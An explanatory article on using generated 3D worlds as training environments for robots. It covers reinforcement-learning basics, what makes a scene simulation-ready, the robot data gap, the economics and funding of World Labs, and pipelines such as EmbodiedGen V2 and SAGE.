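# Generated 3D Worlds as Training Environments for Robots and Embodied Agents

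## What a training environment is, and how it differs from a rendered scene

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a training environment is a world in which an agent can act, observe what happens and improve. Physical robots and characters in virtual worlds are both called embodied agents because they perceive their surroundings and act in them. Engineers have long built training environments by hand inside physics simulators, programs that compute how objects move and collide. Generative AI systems can now produce 3D scenes from a sentence, a photograph or a video. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, opened one such system, Marble, to the public in November 2025 (World Labs, 2025). World Labs' *Research & Insights* pages record the company's move to the chipmaker AMD in September 2026 and the release of a newer model, Atlas, that November.

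Anyone can view a rendered scene, but a robot can train in one only if it meets the requirements for learning. The theory of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, defines these requirements precisely.

### Action, state, observation and reward

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes the basic loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent selects an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The state is the full condition of the world, including every position, speed and mass. A rule written p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r, given the present state s and action a. For the rule to work, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of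 a half-open drawer can't serve as a state because it doesn't show whether the drawer is sliding or at rest.

Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, not the agent, because they count anything the agent cannot change at will as outside it. A training environment for a robot therefore includes a working model of the robot's body as well as the room around it.

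A real robot receives observations, such as camera pixels and joint readings, rather than the state itself. These observations omit parts of the state, such as the weight of the pans in a closed drawer. Adding this restriction turns the loop into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In Kevin Murphy's formulation (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), the agent keeps an internal state, updates it after every action and observation, and uses it to choose the next action. This lets a robot that saw a spoon go into a drawer act on that fact after the drawer has closed.

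### Expected discounted return

The agent's aim fits in one line:

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

OpenAI's tutorial *Key Concepts in RL* derives this quantity. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by γ^t makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for opening a drawer and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.99. Success at step 50 contributes about 0.61, and success at step 100 about 0.37, so opening the drawer sooner scores higher. Discounting also keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example.

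Σ adds up the discounted rewards over a whole run to give the return. E averages the return over all the ways a run could go, because the starting position, the world's response and the agent's choices may all involve chance. A robot that opens the drawer at step 50 in half its runs, and fails in the rest, has an expected return of about 0.30. The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Reinforcement learning is the search for the π with the highest J.

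OpenAI writes the probability of a run as the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy picks a given action and the probability that the world then moves to a given next state. Only the policy belongs to the agent. The environment must provide the starting states, the rule for what happens next, the reward and the observations, while a rendered scene provides only the observations.

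### Policies and how they learn

A policy may always give the same action for the same input, or it may give a probability for each possible action. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error. In Sutton and Barto's example of a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, the actions are voltages at each joint, the reward is +1 for each object placed, and a small penalty discourages jerky movement. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate steps, because a chess program that earned points for captures might take pieces and lose the game. Reinforcement learning requires more of an environment than any other training method, because an untrained policy tries clumsy and unlikely actions, and the environment must also respond correctly to those.

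Imitation learning copies recorded demonstrations. Its most common form is behaviour cloning, which *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes as ordinary regression from observations to actions over a set of recorded pairs. It needs no reward, but collecting good demonstrations is slow and costly because a person usually has to steer the robot remotely or guide its arm by hand. Demonstrations can also be recorded in simulated worlds.

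A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large model that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. It is a kind of policy, and developers can train it by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. Ye and colleagues point out that VLAs need a lot of data, which creates direct demand for generated objects, scenes and demonstrations.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

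"World model" now refers to systems that do very different jobs. The idea dates from 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people think by trying out events on a miniature copy of the world in their heads. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts today's systems by which part of an agent's loop they output.

A renderer outputs observations as pixels for people to view, and its users judge it by how those pixels look. Video generators are renderers, as are interactive systems such as Google's Genie 3 and World Labs' own RTFM, which generate frames in real time as a user moves. A simulator outputs state: geometry, physics and motion that both people and programs can compute with. A planner, much like a policy, takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. World Labs counts VLAs as planners. The essay illustrates the difference with a generated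 drone shot of a city, where the buildings may look flawless from the air but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

World Labs, which sells world-generation tools, says the simulator matters most of the three, but acknowledges that the categories "are not, however, fundamentally separate", since they all rely on the same knowledge of geometry and physics. In principle, a model that can draw a cup from any angle should also be able to predict what happens when a hand pushes it. Some products already combine rendering and simulation. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the company's model can rebuild a space in explicit 3D from a few images, then generate the colour and depth images that a simulated robot's sensors would record as it moved through the space. Conventional robot simulators overlap with renderers too. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, for instance, combines a physics engine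 with a ray-tracing renderer, which produces images for the simulated robot's cameras.

World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) divides an interactive world into a record of what exists, rules for how actions and physics change it, and observations of the result. A 3D scene exported from Marble contains only the record, at one moment. The physics engine that loads the file supplies the rules for change. On this reading, Marble outputs a starting state, and Marble and an engine together make a simulator.

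### What an agent can do in a mesh, a splat or a video

A mesh describes a surface as a net of flat polygons, usually triangles. Meshes are the standard input for physics engines, as Ye and colleagues note, because they explicitly define where each surface lies and how its pieces connect. An agent can bump into a mesh, stand on it or press against it. Engines generally calculate this contact using a collision mesh, a simplified version that requires less computation. World Labs says the collision meshes that Marble exports have 100,000 to 200,000 triangles, compared with roughly 600,000 or a million in its meshes for viewing. If a whole room is one continuous mesh, its drawers are solid but as fixed as its walls.

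A Gaussian splat stores a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, each with its own position and shape. Splats look realistic and can be drawn in real time. An agent can move a camera through one and practise recognising objects or finding its way by sight. But its gripper would pass through a worktop, because the blobs do not define a surface that a physics engine can use to calculate contact. Researchers have found ways round this. Ye and colleagues cite PhysGaussian, which also treats each blob as a particle in a physics simulation. The usual, simpler practice is to pair a splat for appearance with a collision mesh for contact.

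The splat is Marble's most faithful version of a scene, and the mesh derived from it does not always match. World Labs warns that its high-quality meshes can have holes, uneven geometry and floating fragments, especially around thin, transparent or reflective objects. In a kitchen, these include the glasses, the taps and many of the handles.

A frame-by-frame video model generates each new image from the history so far and the agent's latest action. The agent can act and see a response without a mesh or hand-written rules for how water pours. However, the state of the world exists only as temporary activity inside a neural network. World Labs argues in *3D as code* that such a world is hard to inspect, edit or replay exactly, and that kicking a ball and deleting a wall become the same type of input. The company sells exportable 3D scenes, so it has an interest in saying this, but the difficulty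 of inspection is real. A training program can't look up how far a drawer has opened in a generated video, and has to estimate it from the pixels.

### A generated kitchen

NVIDIA has published a worked example that begins with a kitchen from Marble. The developer imports a splat for the kitchen's appearance and a collision mesh for contact into Isaac Sim, scales both to real dimensions, aligns them with a ground plane, and adds physics colliders and lighting. A wheeled robot, the Nova Carter, can then drive around the kitchen under keyboard control without passing through the furniture. This is most of what a robot needs from the room to practise navigation, but the drawers can't open because none of these steps adds sliding joints.

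A robot that must open a drawer needs much more from a generated kitchen than a person who only wants to look at it. The viewer doesn't even need the kitchen to be the right size, since a half-scale kitchen looks identical from half the distance.

| | What a viewer needs | What a robot opening a drawer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Convincing images from wherever the camera goes | Images close enough to real ones for the policy to find the handle |
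| Scale | Consistent proportions | True dimensions, so that the gripper fits the handle |
| Solid surfaces | None | A handle that stops the fingers, and a cabinet that stops the arm |
| Hinges and slides | None | A joint with a direction of travel and limits at both ends |
| Mass | None | A realistic weight, which affects how hard the robot must pull |
| Friction | None | Realistic grip on the handle and resistance in the slide |
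| Success check | The viewer's own opinion | A test that a program can run after every step |
| Reset | None | A closed drawer and a robot back at its starting place, for every new attempt |

Ordinary 3D generators don't supply most of the items in the right-hand column. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), which presents a system for generating objects for robot simulation, reports that meshes from such generators typically lack real-world scale, mass, friction and any collision representation, and may have gaps in their surfaces. Content is "sim-ready" if it runs in a physics simulator without manual repair. Ye and colleagues say this requires valid geometry, physical parameters, working joints and a file format that the simulator accepts. Their definition covers the table down to friction. It doesn't include the success check and the reset, which belong to the task rather than to any object, so a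 person or program must add them even to a sim-ready kitchen.

People have often filled such gaps by hand. In a demonstration that World Labs describes, a robot arm stacks bins inside a warehouse generated by Marble, but the researcher added the arm, the conveyor belt and the boxes in Isaac Sim as separate assets.

ManiSkill, an open-source robot simulator, includes a complete version of the drawer task. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer* picks a cabinet and one of its drawers at random and allows the robot 100 steps. The reward rises as the gripper nears the handle and again as the drawer slides out, to a maximum of 5. The task counts as a success when the drawer has passed a set point and is almost still. The written description puts that point at 90% open, but the code tests for 75%, which matters when comparing success rates. The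 reward reaches its maximum as soon as the drawer passes the set point, even if the drawer is still moving too fast to count as a success.

Both calculations read the drawer's exact position from the simulator. In a real kitchen, getting that position would require a sensor on the drawer or an estimate from camera images. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) lists precise object positions, contacts and forces among the information that simulation provides and that is hard to get from hardware. It also notes that simulation removes the need to reset a physical scene after every trial. In ManiSkill, a few lines of code reset the scene by closing every drawer and placing the robot 1.6 to 1.8 metres from the cabinet, turned up to 9 degrees away from facing it directly, so that each attempt starts slightly differently.

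Even this task has faults in its physics. The cabinets come from PartNet-Mobility, an existing dataset of objects with moving parts, but according to a comment in the code, drawers may open by themselves on the first step when the simulation runs on a GPU. The programmer suspected badly proportioned meshes and worked around the problem by adding an extra physics step to the reset.

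## Why a generated world may be worth more for training than for viewing

Turning a generated kitchen into a place where a robot can practise takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if the practice is valuable. The case for this practice is that robots have little experience to learn from, and simulators can produce it in bulk. But simulators need worlds to simulate, and generative models may supply these far more cheaply than people can build them by hand.

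### The shortage of robot experience

Language models learned from text and images that people had already put on the internet. A robot policy needs video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and the internet holds almost none of that. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated the shortfall by starting with the time a person would need to read and view everything that goes into training a large vision-language model, which is about 100,000 years. The figure comes from a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and relies on common rules for converting words and images into time. The largest robot dataset then reported held about one year of experience, which many operators had collected in less than a year by steering robots remotely. At that rate, collecting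 as much robot data as a large vision-language model trains on would take about 100,000 years.

The estimate is rough. It compares human reading time with robot running time, and nobody knows whether a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a language model. It also assumes that data collection never speeds up, but it already has. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist AI in November 2025, describes 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, or about 31 years. By the time of *GEN-1* in 2026, the company had half a million hours, or about 57 years. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports more than 100,000 hours. By Goldberg's measure, the gap has narrowed from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. If the largest dataset doubled every year, the gap would close in about 11 years.

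Generalist AI says that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The company trains its models on real recordings, so it has an interest in that conclusion. According to The Robot Report, it also acknowledged that GEN-0 did not perform well enough for commercial use. Its next model used more data, but also better algorithms and more computing power.

Goldberg's editorial says simulated data works well for robots that walk or fly but calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Goldberg would rather close the gap by putting robots to work using conventional engineering alongside machine learning, and letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years this way, although all of it comes from the narrow task of sorting packages. The 100,000-year gap therefore does not by itself justify investing in simulated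 kitchens, and Goldberg does not supply the further argument needed.

### What a simulator adds

That argument begins with the volume of experience a simulator can produce. Suppose a robot takes 30 seconds for each attempt at opening a drawer, so that it makes 2,880 attempts a day if it works day and night. A simulator that runs 4,096 copies of the robot and the drawer at the same speed makes about 11.8 million. Each day of simulation adds about 11 years of experience, so one simulator would accumulate 100,000 years' worth in a little over 24 years, and ten would do it in under three.

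The comparison overstates the real robot's output because it leaves out repairs and the time someone needs to close the drawer. If closing it takes another 30 seconds, the robot's daily total halves to 1,440. The comparison also favors the simulator by leaving out the cost of computing, which depends heavily on the task. World Labs says that simulating rigid objects, soft objects, fluids and cloth together costs orders of magnitude more than simulating one kind alone. The comparison also assumes that each of the 11.8 million simulated attempts at the same drawer teaches something new.

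Accuracy is the most serious omission. If the simulated drawer slides too easily, it does so in all 4,096 copies. More attempts average out random errors, but not an error that every copy shares. Even if a policy learned only a thousandth as much from a simulated attempt as from a real one, 4,096 copies would still match about four real robots. But that fraction would not stay fixed, because further attempts add nothing once the policy has learned all it can from the faulty drawer.

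Simulation also offers things that extra hardware cannot. An untrained policy may drive its gripper into a cabinet, which can break a real robot but does no damage in a simulator. A program can also save the simulated state, pull a handle, restore the state and then pull harder, whereas a real robot cannot return to exactly the same moment. Any difference in the result comes from the action or from randomness that the program controls. World Labs counts these alternative outcomes among simulation's advantages for training.

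The same repeatability helps developers choose between versions of a policy. World Labs tested each saved version of one robot's policies 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality, dividing the trials equally between familiar and unfamiliar object positions. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points over the 50 real trials in each group, and about 1.6 over the 1,000 simulated trials. The simulated test could therefore detect a five-point improvement that the real test would probably miss, though the developer would still need evidence that the improvement carries over to the real robot.

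### What generation adds

Without generation, someone has to build each of these worlds. World Labs describes building a simulation for every real task as costly and hard to scale, and developers have usually reused a small number of scenes with variations. One common method, domain randomization, varies the colours, lighting, friction and other properties of a scene during training. The robot trains in many versions of a kitchen, but the cupboards usually stay in the same place. A generative model could replace 4,096 copies of one kitchen with 4,096 different kitchens, which matters for a robot that will work in homes it has never seen.

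Developers can also choose which worlds to generate. World Labs describes a cycle in which developers test a policy in simulation, find where it fails, create more situations like those and train again. If a robot struggles with drawers beneath a low worktop, a developer can generate kitchens with low worktops instead of waiting for the robot to come across them.

It is less clear how much labour this saves. As the drawer task showed, a generated room usually lacks joints, masses and a success check. World Labs also warns that generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, which makes the physics engine produce nonsense. Inspecting 4,096 kitchens for ten minutes each would take one person about 17 working weeks. Generating worlds in bulk saves much labour only if programs can also do most of the inspection and repair.

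### The case as World Labs and Google DeepMind make it

World Labs calls the simulator "the linchpin" of its three kinds of world model. It argues that a renderer is meant to produce images that look plausible, so its output "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". A program can use a simulator's geometry, physics and motion to derive both the images a viewer wants and the consequences a robot needs to learn about. World Labs concludes that a model that masters simulation can also render and plan, while a model that masters only rendering or only planning cannot do the other two.

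That last step is open to doubt, partly because of evidence in the same essay. World Labs notes that several robotics laboratories have used a video model built for rendering as the basis of a system that predicts both what will happen and what a robot should do. If this works well, a good enough renderer may already contain much of what a simulator needs.

World Labs supports the commercial side of its argument with NVIDIA's estimate that the potential market for Omniverse, NVIDIA's industrial simulation platform, is more than a trillion dollars. The estimate covers factories, warehouses, supply chains and digital twins (simulated copies of real facilities). Robot training is only part of that total, which represents what customers might one day spend.

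Google DeepMind also puts training first, but with a different kind of system. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) introduced the company's interactive world model and called world models a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, because they make it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". A curriculum here is a sequence of worlds and tasks that keeps giving the agent something new to learn. Users can also change a Genie 3 world by typing an instruction, such as to alter the weather or add a character, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter see this as a source of "what if" cases that prepare agents for the unexpected. They also expect developers to use the worlds to look for agents' weaknesses.

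According to TechCrunch's *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*, Fruchter said that Genie 3 had implications for education, games and creative prototyping, but that its "real unlock" would be training agents for general-purpose tasks.

World Labs and DeepMind agree that training matters most, but World Labs classes Genie 3 as a renderer, a kind of model it says cannot be trusted to train a robot. DeepMind's evidence in August 2025 came from placing SIMA, an agent for virtual worlds, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and giving it goals to reach. This tested whether an existing agent could act in those worlds, but did not settle whether an agent could improve by practising in them. SIMA acted by sending navigation commands, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed the narrow range of actions and the limit of a few minutes per session among the model's weaknesses. They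 also explained that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal, so a training program would have to get its reward from another source.

### Training value and viewing value

A definition makes it easier to see what these claims depend on. Let W be the set of worlds that a developer already uses for training, and w a new world that the developer might add. The training value of w is then:

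V(w) = k[J(W + w) − J(W)] − c(w)

J(W) is the expected return, on real robots, of a policy trained in W. J(W + w) is the same quantity after the developer adds the new world, w. The factor k converts return into money, so it depends on how many times robots will do the task and how much each success is worth. The cost, c(w), includes generating the world, repairing it and paying for the computing time to train in it.

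Suppose a fleet of robots will open a million drawers, and each success is worth 5 cents. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, J is the success rate and k is $50,000. Suppose also that robots trained in 100 kitchens fail 40% of the time, and that the failure rate halves whenever the number of kitchens quadruples. These numbers are invented, but gains typically shrink as a system learns from more examples of the same kind.

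| Kitchens used in training | Failure rate on real drawers | Gain from the added kitchens, before costs | Gain per added kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| 400 | 20% | $10,000 | $33.33 |
| 1,600 | 10% | $5,000 | $4.17 |
| 6,400 | 5% | $2,500 | $0.52 |

If each kitchen costs $10 to generate, repair and use, the first 300 extra kitchens earn back their cost on average, but the next 1,200 do not. If a person builds each kitchen by hand for $1,000, none of them do. Cheap generation can therefore make extra training worlds profitable, but only up to a certain number. With ten times as many drawers to open, every gain in the table is ten times as large, and the $10 kitchens remain worthwhile up to 1,600 kitchens.

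The value also depends on transfer, because J measures success on real robots. If only half of the improvement in simulation carries over, every gain in the table halves. The gain can even be negative. A simulated kitchen whose drawers open too easily may teach a robot to pull too gently, and the developer would be better off without it even if it were free.

The value of a world for viewing doesn't depend on transfer or the size of a training set. Someone who wants a generated kitchen as a film set or a renovation proposal only needs to look at it, so the friction in the drawers doesn't matter. The 1,600th client still needs a picture of their own, even if 1,599 kitchens have already been sold to other people. A large supply of generated scenes may lower prices through competition between sellers, but it doesn't make each new scene less useful to its viewer.

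A generated world can be worth more for training than for viewing, because a better policy can be copied to every robot that runs it at almost no extra cost. World Labs says that a task rebuilt once as a simulation can be reused for new policies and different robots, which would spread the cost across many customers. Viewing has a similar advantage when millions of people watch the same film or play the same game. Training is worth more only when the improvement transfers, enough robots use it, and the new world contains something the policy has not already learned.

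Developers can influence the last of these conditions. The table assumes that each new kitchen is much like the others. A new kitchen of a kind where the policy fails could be worth far more than another typical one, so choosing worlds well can slow the decline.

### What buyers have paid

World Labs's funding shows that investors see great value in generated worlds, but it is much weaker evidence of which use they are paying for. In February, World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in new funding from investors including the chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA. It listed storytelling and creativity ahead of robotics among the fields it hoped to change. Singh (2026), in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*, reported for Reuters that the company did not disclose its valuation, and that Bloomberg had earlier described talks at a valuation of about $5 billion.

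Autodesk, which makes design software, contributed $200 million to World Labs' $1 billion round. Its chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, linked the investment to what people could "imagine, design, and build", according to Frontier Enterprise's *World Labs musters $1 billion in fresh funds*. That goal is closer to viewing than to training robots. AMD's venture arm named both uses in *Investing in World Labs* (2026), which described a path from generative media to interactive 3D creation, robotics and simulation of the real world.

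AMD then agreed on 28 September to buy all of World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. The two companies had been working together since the previous year to make World Labs' models run well on AMD's chips, according to *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026). AMD announced on 16 November that the purchase was complete, according to *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (EconoTimes, 2026). Fei-Fei Li is now AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president.

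AMD's stated reasons for buying World Labs have more to do with chips than with selling training worlds. According to Gibson's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026), AMD said in September that it wanted researchers who could show it how AI workloads were changing, including in robotics and simulation, so that it could plan future hardware. When the deal closed, AMD said the team would continue its basic research on models and work with AMD's engineers, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). The $8.2 billion therefore paid for a research staff, a famous scientist, a model business and help in competing with NVIDIA, as well as any prospect of training robots.

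The difference between the $8.2 billion and the $5 billion reported in January may not be due to robotics, even though World Labs bought a robotics company in between. World Labs never confirmed the earlier figure. It had also raised $1 billion and introduced its Atlas model by the time of the AMD agreement, and an acquirer may pay extra for control.

The robotics company was SceniX, and its sale comes closest to putting a price on training worlds alone. World Labs (2026) announced the purchase on 21 July but did not give the price. SceniX built simulations of real robots, objects and tasks to train and test policies, and World Labs has since reported that policies trained only in such simulations ran on real robots for an hour at a time. SceniX's method starts by recording a particular real task, so even a known price would not show what generated worlds in general are worth.

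For now, viewing has the stronger market. World Labs describes the renderer as "by far the most commercially mature" of the three kinds of model, with image and video products already selling to consumers and businesses. It says almost all recent robot demonstrations were done in tightly controlled laboratories, and none had shown the reliability everyday work requires. This limits what anyone should pay for a training world today. In the formula, k depends on how much useful work robots do, so even a large improvement in a policy earns little while few robots are ready to use it.

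## How a generated scene is made fit for simulation

Programs furnished houses for simulated robots well before today's 3D generators appeared. ProcTHOR (2022), whose houses were used to train navigation agents, samples floor plans and places furniture according to hand-written rules. Infinigen Indoors (2024) uses more elaborate rules to build photorealistic rooms. *D3D-GEN* (Do, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) describes such layouts as sterile and skewed towards simple rectangular rooms. Holodeck (2024) added a language model, GPT-4, to turn a text request into constraints, such as a lamp standing on a desk. An optimiser then looks for object positions that satisfy them. The objects come from Objaverse, an existing library of 3D models, so a Holodeck room can contain only objects in that library.

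Newer systems generate the objects as well. *EmbodiedGen V2*, published in July 2026 by a team mostly from Horizon Robotics, describes a system that turns a sentence into a world that a physics simulator can load. A developer might type "put the pen in the pen holder", which is close to an example in the software's tutorial (the robotics firm D-Robotics hosts a copy).

### From a sentence to a scene graph

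A language model first sorts what the scene needs into five roles: the robot, the background room, the main piece of furniture, the objects the robot must handle, and distractors, which are props with no part in the task. For the pen, it might list a robot arm, a study, a desk, the pen and its holder, and, as distractors, a notebook and a lamp. In a second query, the model arranges these in a tree called a scene graph. The desk and the robot branch from the study, which is the root, and everything else branches from the desk. Each link records a relation such as ON or INSIDE, and each object gets a description of its appearance.

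This step fails if the model misreads the task. The graph must describe how the task begins, while the instruction describes how it should end, so a graph with the pen already in the holder would leave the robot nothing to do. *EmbodiedGen V2* lists violated task constraints among the main reasons finished worlds fail inspection. The system also restricts these scenes to rigid objects, so the desk's drawers will not open. Other parts of the toolkit can produce soft objects, including clothes.

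### From a description to a solid object

The system can take each object from a library or make it from its description. To make the holder, it uses a text-to-image model to draw it and a second model to cut it out of the picture. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks that the picture shows the right object in full. An image-to-3D model then produces a Gaussian splat and a mesh.

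These generators often fail, for example by cutting off part of an object, duplicating it or attaching stray material to it. The system checks the result from several angles and tries again with a new random seed if it finds a fault. On a single attempt, 76.2% of pictures pass the first check, 75.9% of meshes pass the geometry check, and 91.0% of finished objects still match the original description. A valid object takes 1.35 attempts on average.

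The mesh may have gaps, or edges where surfaces join in ways that are impossible in a solid object. A repair program closes the gaps and simplifies the mesh, and the system copies the splat's colours onto its surface. When the developers skipped the repair, the time per object rose from 2.6 minutes to 21.3, and the average mesh grew from 1.4 megabytes to 52. The share of acceptable objects hardly changed, so the main benefits of repair are faster processing and smaller meshes, which both matter when a simulator loads hundreds of objects at once.

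The holder also needs a collision shape. Physics engines calculate contact most easily between convex shapes, which have no dents or hollows. But the tightest convex shape around a pen holder would fill its opening, so a pen would rest on top even though the camera showed an open holder. The CoACD algorithm avoids this by splitting the holder into several convex pieces, which can form the base and walls and leave the middle empty. The pieces only approximate the original shape, so they may still narrow the opening. If the algorithm fails, the system uses the original mesh.

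To test this step, the developers had a simulated arm lift 200 objects four times each. With convex pieces as the collision shape, 98.6% of the lifts succeeded (about 11 failures in 800 attempts). With the full visual mesh, 96.5% succeeded (28 failures).

### Estimating size, mass and friction

Image-to-3D models produce meshes in arbitrary units, so a pen and a lamp post may come out the same height. A vision-language model estimates each object's real size, mass and friction from its category and pictures of it from several sides. The system then rescales the mesh, collision shape and splat together, and stores the mass and friction with the object.

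A person can often spot a wrong size by comparing the object with its neighbours, and mismatched sizes are another main reason for rejecting finished worlds. A wrong mass is invisible, because a picture may not show whether a painted holder is plastic or steel, or whether it has a weighted base.

Suppose the model estimates that a pen holder weighs 60 grams when the real one weighs 300. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a sideways push of about 0.18 newtons will start the simulated holder sliding, while the real one needs about 0.88. A policy trained on the light holder may learn to be needlessly careful around the rim. Overestimating the weight is worse, because the policy may learn to press the pen against a holder that slides away in reality.

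The model estimates mass and friction as ranges, so a developer can sample different values during training. This is a form of domain randomization, and it helps if the range contains the true value. *EmbodiedGen V2* does not report comparing the estimates with measurements of real objects.

Another stage labels where a robot can hold each object. One model divides the mesh into parts, such as the barrel and clip of the pen, and a vision-language model names the parts and describes their uses. A third model proposes grasps. The system tests each grasp in simulation by closing the gripper on the object, then lifting, disturbing and lowering it. It discards any grasp in which the object slips more than 5 centimetres or turns more than 30 degrees, which are generous limits for a pen.

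Even so, only half of 200 test objects had valid part labels and either at least one working grasp or an exemption from needing one. Exemptions were for objects, such as large appliances, that no gripper could lift. The division into parts was acceptable for 69.5% of objects. Of those that also received valid labels, 72.5% had a working grasp or an exemption.

### Placing the objects and exporting the world

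The system places objects from the root of the tree outwards, so the desk is in position before anything goes on it. Larger objects go before smaller ones. For each object, the system tries positions p until it finds one that meets three conditions:

p ∈ H,  Support(B(p), H) = 1,  IoU(B(p), ∪ B_j) = 0

H is the region where the object may be placed, here the desktop, and B(p) is the object's footprint at position p. The Support condition rules out unstable positions, such as a holder hanging over the edge. The B_j are the footprints of objects already on the desk. IoU (intersection over union) is the area where two shapes overlap divided by the total area they cover, so it is zero when the new footprint doesn't overlap an existing one. The pen and holder must also be in front of the robot and within its reach.

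Footprints don't include height or balance, so the system lets the movable objects settle under gravity in a physics simulator called SAPIEN. This removes small overlaps and drops floating objects onto the desk. A narrow holder with an uneven base can topple at this stage, and a round pen can roll. Unstable placement is another common fault in rejected worlds.

The system exports each object in URDF, a standard file format for robots and other jointed objects, and converts it to the formats that other simulators need. *EmbodiedGen V2* shows one layout running in six simulators without manual changes, and RoboVerse's *Tutorial 16* explains how to load such layouts into its multi-simulator platform.

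The six sets of images show that the files load and look alike, but the developers give no measurements of whether a dropped pen bounces or slides the same way in each simulator. Ye and colleagues note that URDF lacks native support for complex contact models, so some details of contact may depend on the simulator.

Generating a world from scratch takes about 48 minutes on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, and the background accounts for more than half of that. At this rate, 4,096 worlds would take one card about 136 days. Reusing backgrounds and objects from a library reduces the time to minutes per world but makes the worlds somewhat less varied. The final output is the scene graph and the assembled world. The developer still has to supply a test of whether the pen has ended up in the holder.

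### What the success rates measure

*EmbodiedGen V2* summarises its quality with three figures.

| Result | How the developers measured it | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% human acceptance | Annotators judged 200 objects on shape, hidden surfaces, match to the input and general usability | True size, mass and friction |
| 98.6% collision success | A simulated arm grasped the objects from above at four angles and lifted them | Hollow interiors, pushing, sliding and insertion |
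| 83.3% of worlds usable without changes | The developers inspected 150 worlds for stability, scale, layout, fit to the task and whether a robot could do it | Whether the physics matches any real scene |

The lifting test depends very little on the estimated mass and friction. A gripper that presses on each side with 10 newtons can hold about 400 grams even if the friction coefficient is only 0.2, so it would lift the pen whether the model had estimated its mass at 5 grams or 50. The test also doesn't check the inside of the holder, so a holder with a blocked mouth could pass even though the pen wouldn't fit in it.

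Of the 150 worlds, 125 (83.3%) passed, with a margin of sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way. The developers say that a new attempt or a small manual adjustment can usually fix the others. Users can also type a correction, such as moving the holder. A language model then selects an editing tool, which checks for collisions before it changes anything.

Larger scenes are also more likely to contain faults. If 96.5% of objects are acceptable and faults occur independently, a five-object world has about an 84% chance of having only acceptable objects. The test worlds averaged 5.19 objects each, and 83.3% of the worlds passed. The match may be a coincidence, because worlds also fail when objects are badly placed. For a room with 48 objects, the same calculation gives only an 18% chance that every object is acceptable.

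*EmbodiedGen V2* quotes a study in which robots trained in these worlds improved from 21.7% to 75.0% success on real pick-and-place tasks. Rough estimates of mass and friction can therefore be good enough for some purposes. Putting a pen in a holder is more demanding because the pen has to pass through a narrow opening without knocking the holder over.

### Agents that check each placement

A room with more objects needs more checking as it is built. *SAGE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and three universities that runs a physics simulator while it builds a room. A language model agent decides the order in which to use tools that create an empty room and add, move or remove objects.

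Two components, called critics, return feedback after the agent acts. The visual critic is a vision-language model that inspects the room from above and from its four corners for problems such as a desk without a chair. The physics critic loads the room into the simulator Isaac Sim and checks whether anything moves.

If the agent adds a pillow standing on its edge, the pillow falls over in the simulator. The system records where it lands, runs the simulation again from there, and accepts the new position if the pillow stays still. If every candidate position fails, the critic may suggest a smaller object or a different surface. A room with 20 objects takes about 10 minutes when object generation is split across eight graphics processors.

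Xia and colleagues compared 30 of SAGE's rooms with rooms from Holodeck and SceneWeaver, another agent-based system.

| | Objects per room | Objects in collision | Objects that stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 30.3 | 22.0% | 63.8% |
| SceneWeaver | 24.4 | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| SAGE | 48.2 | 1.9% | 99.9% |

SAGE has an advantage here because it rejects unstable placements using the same simulator that supplies the score. In a separate trial, 80.3% of objects were stable without either critic. Adding only the physics critic, which performs this check, raised that to 99.6%.

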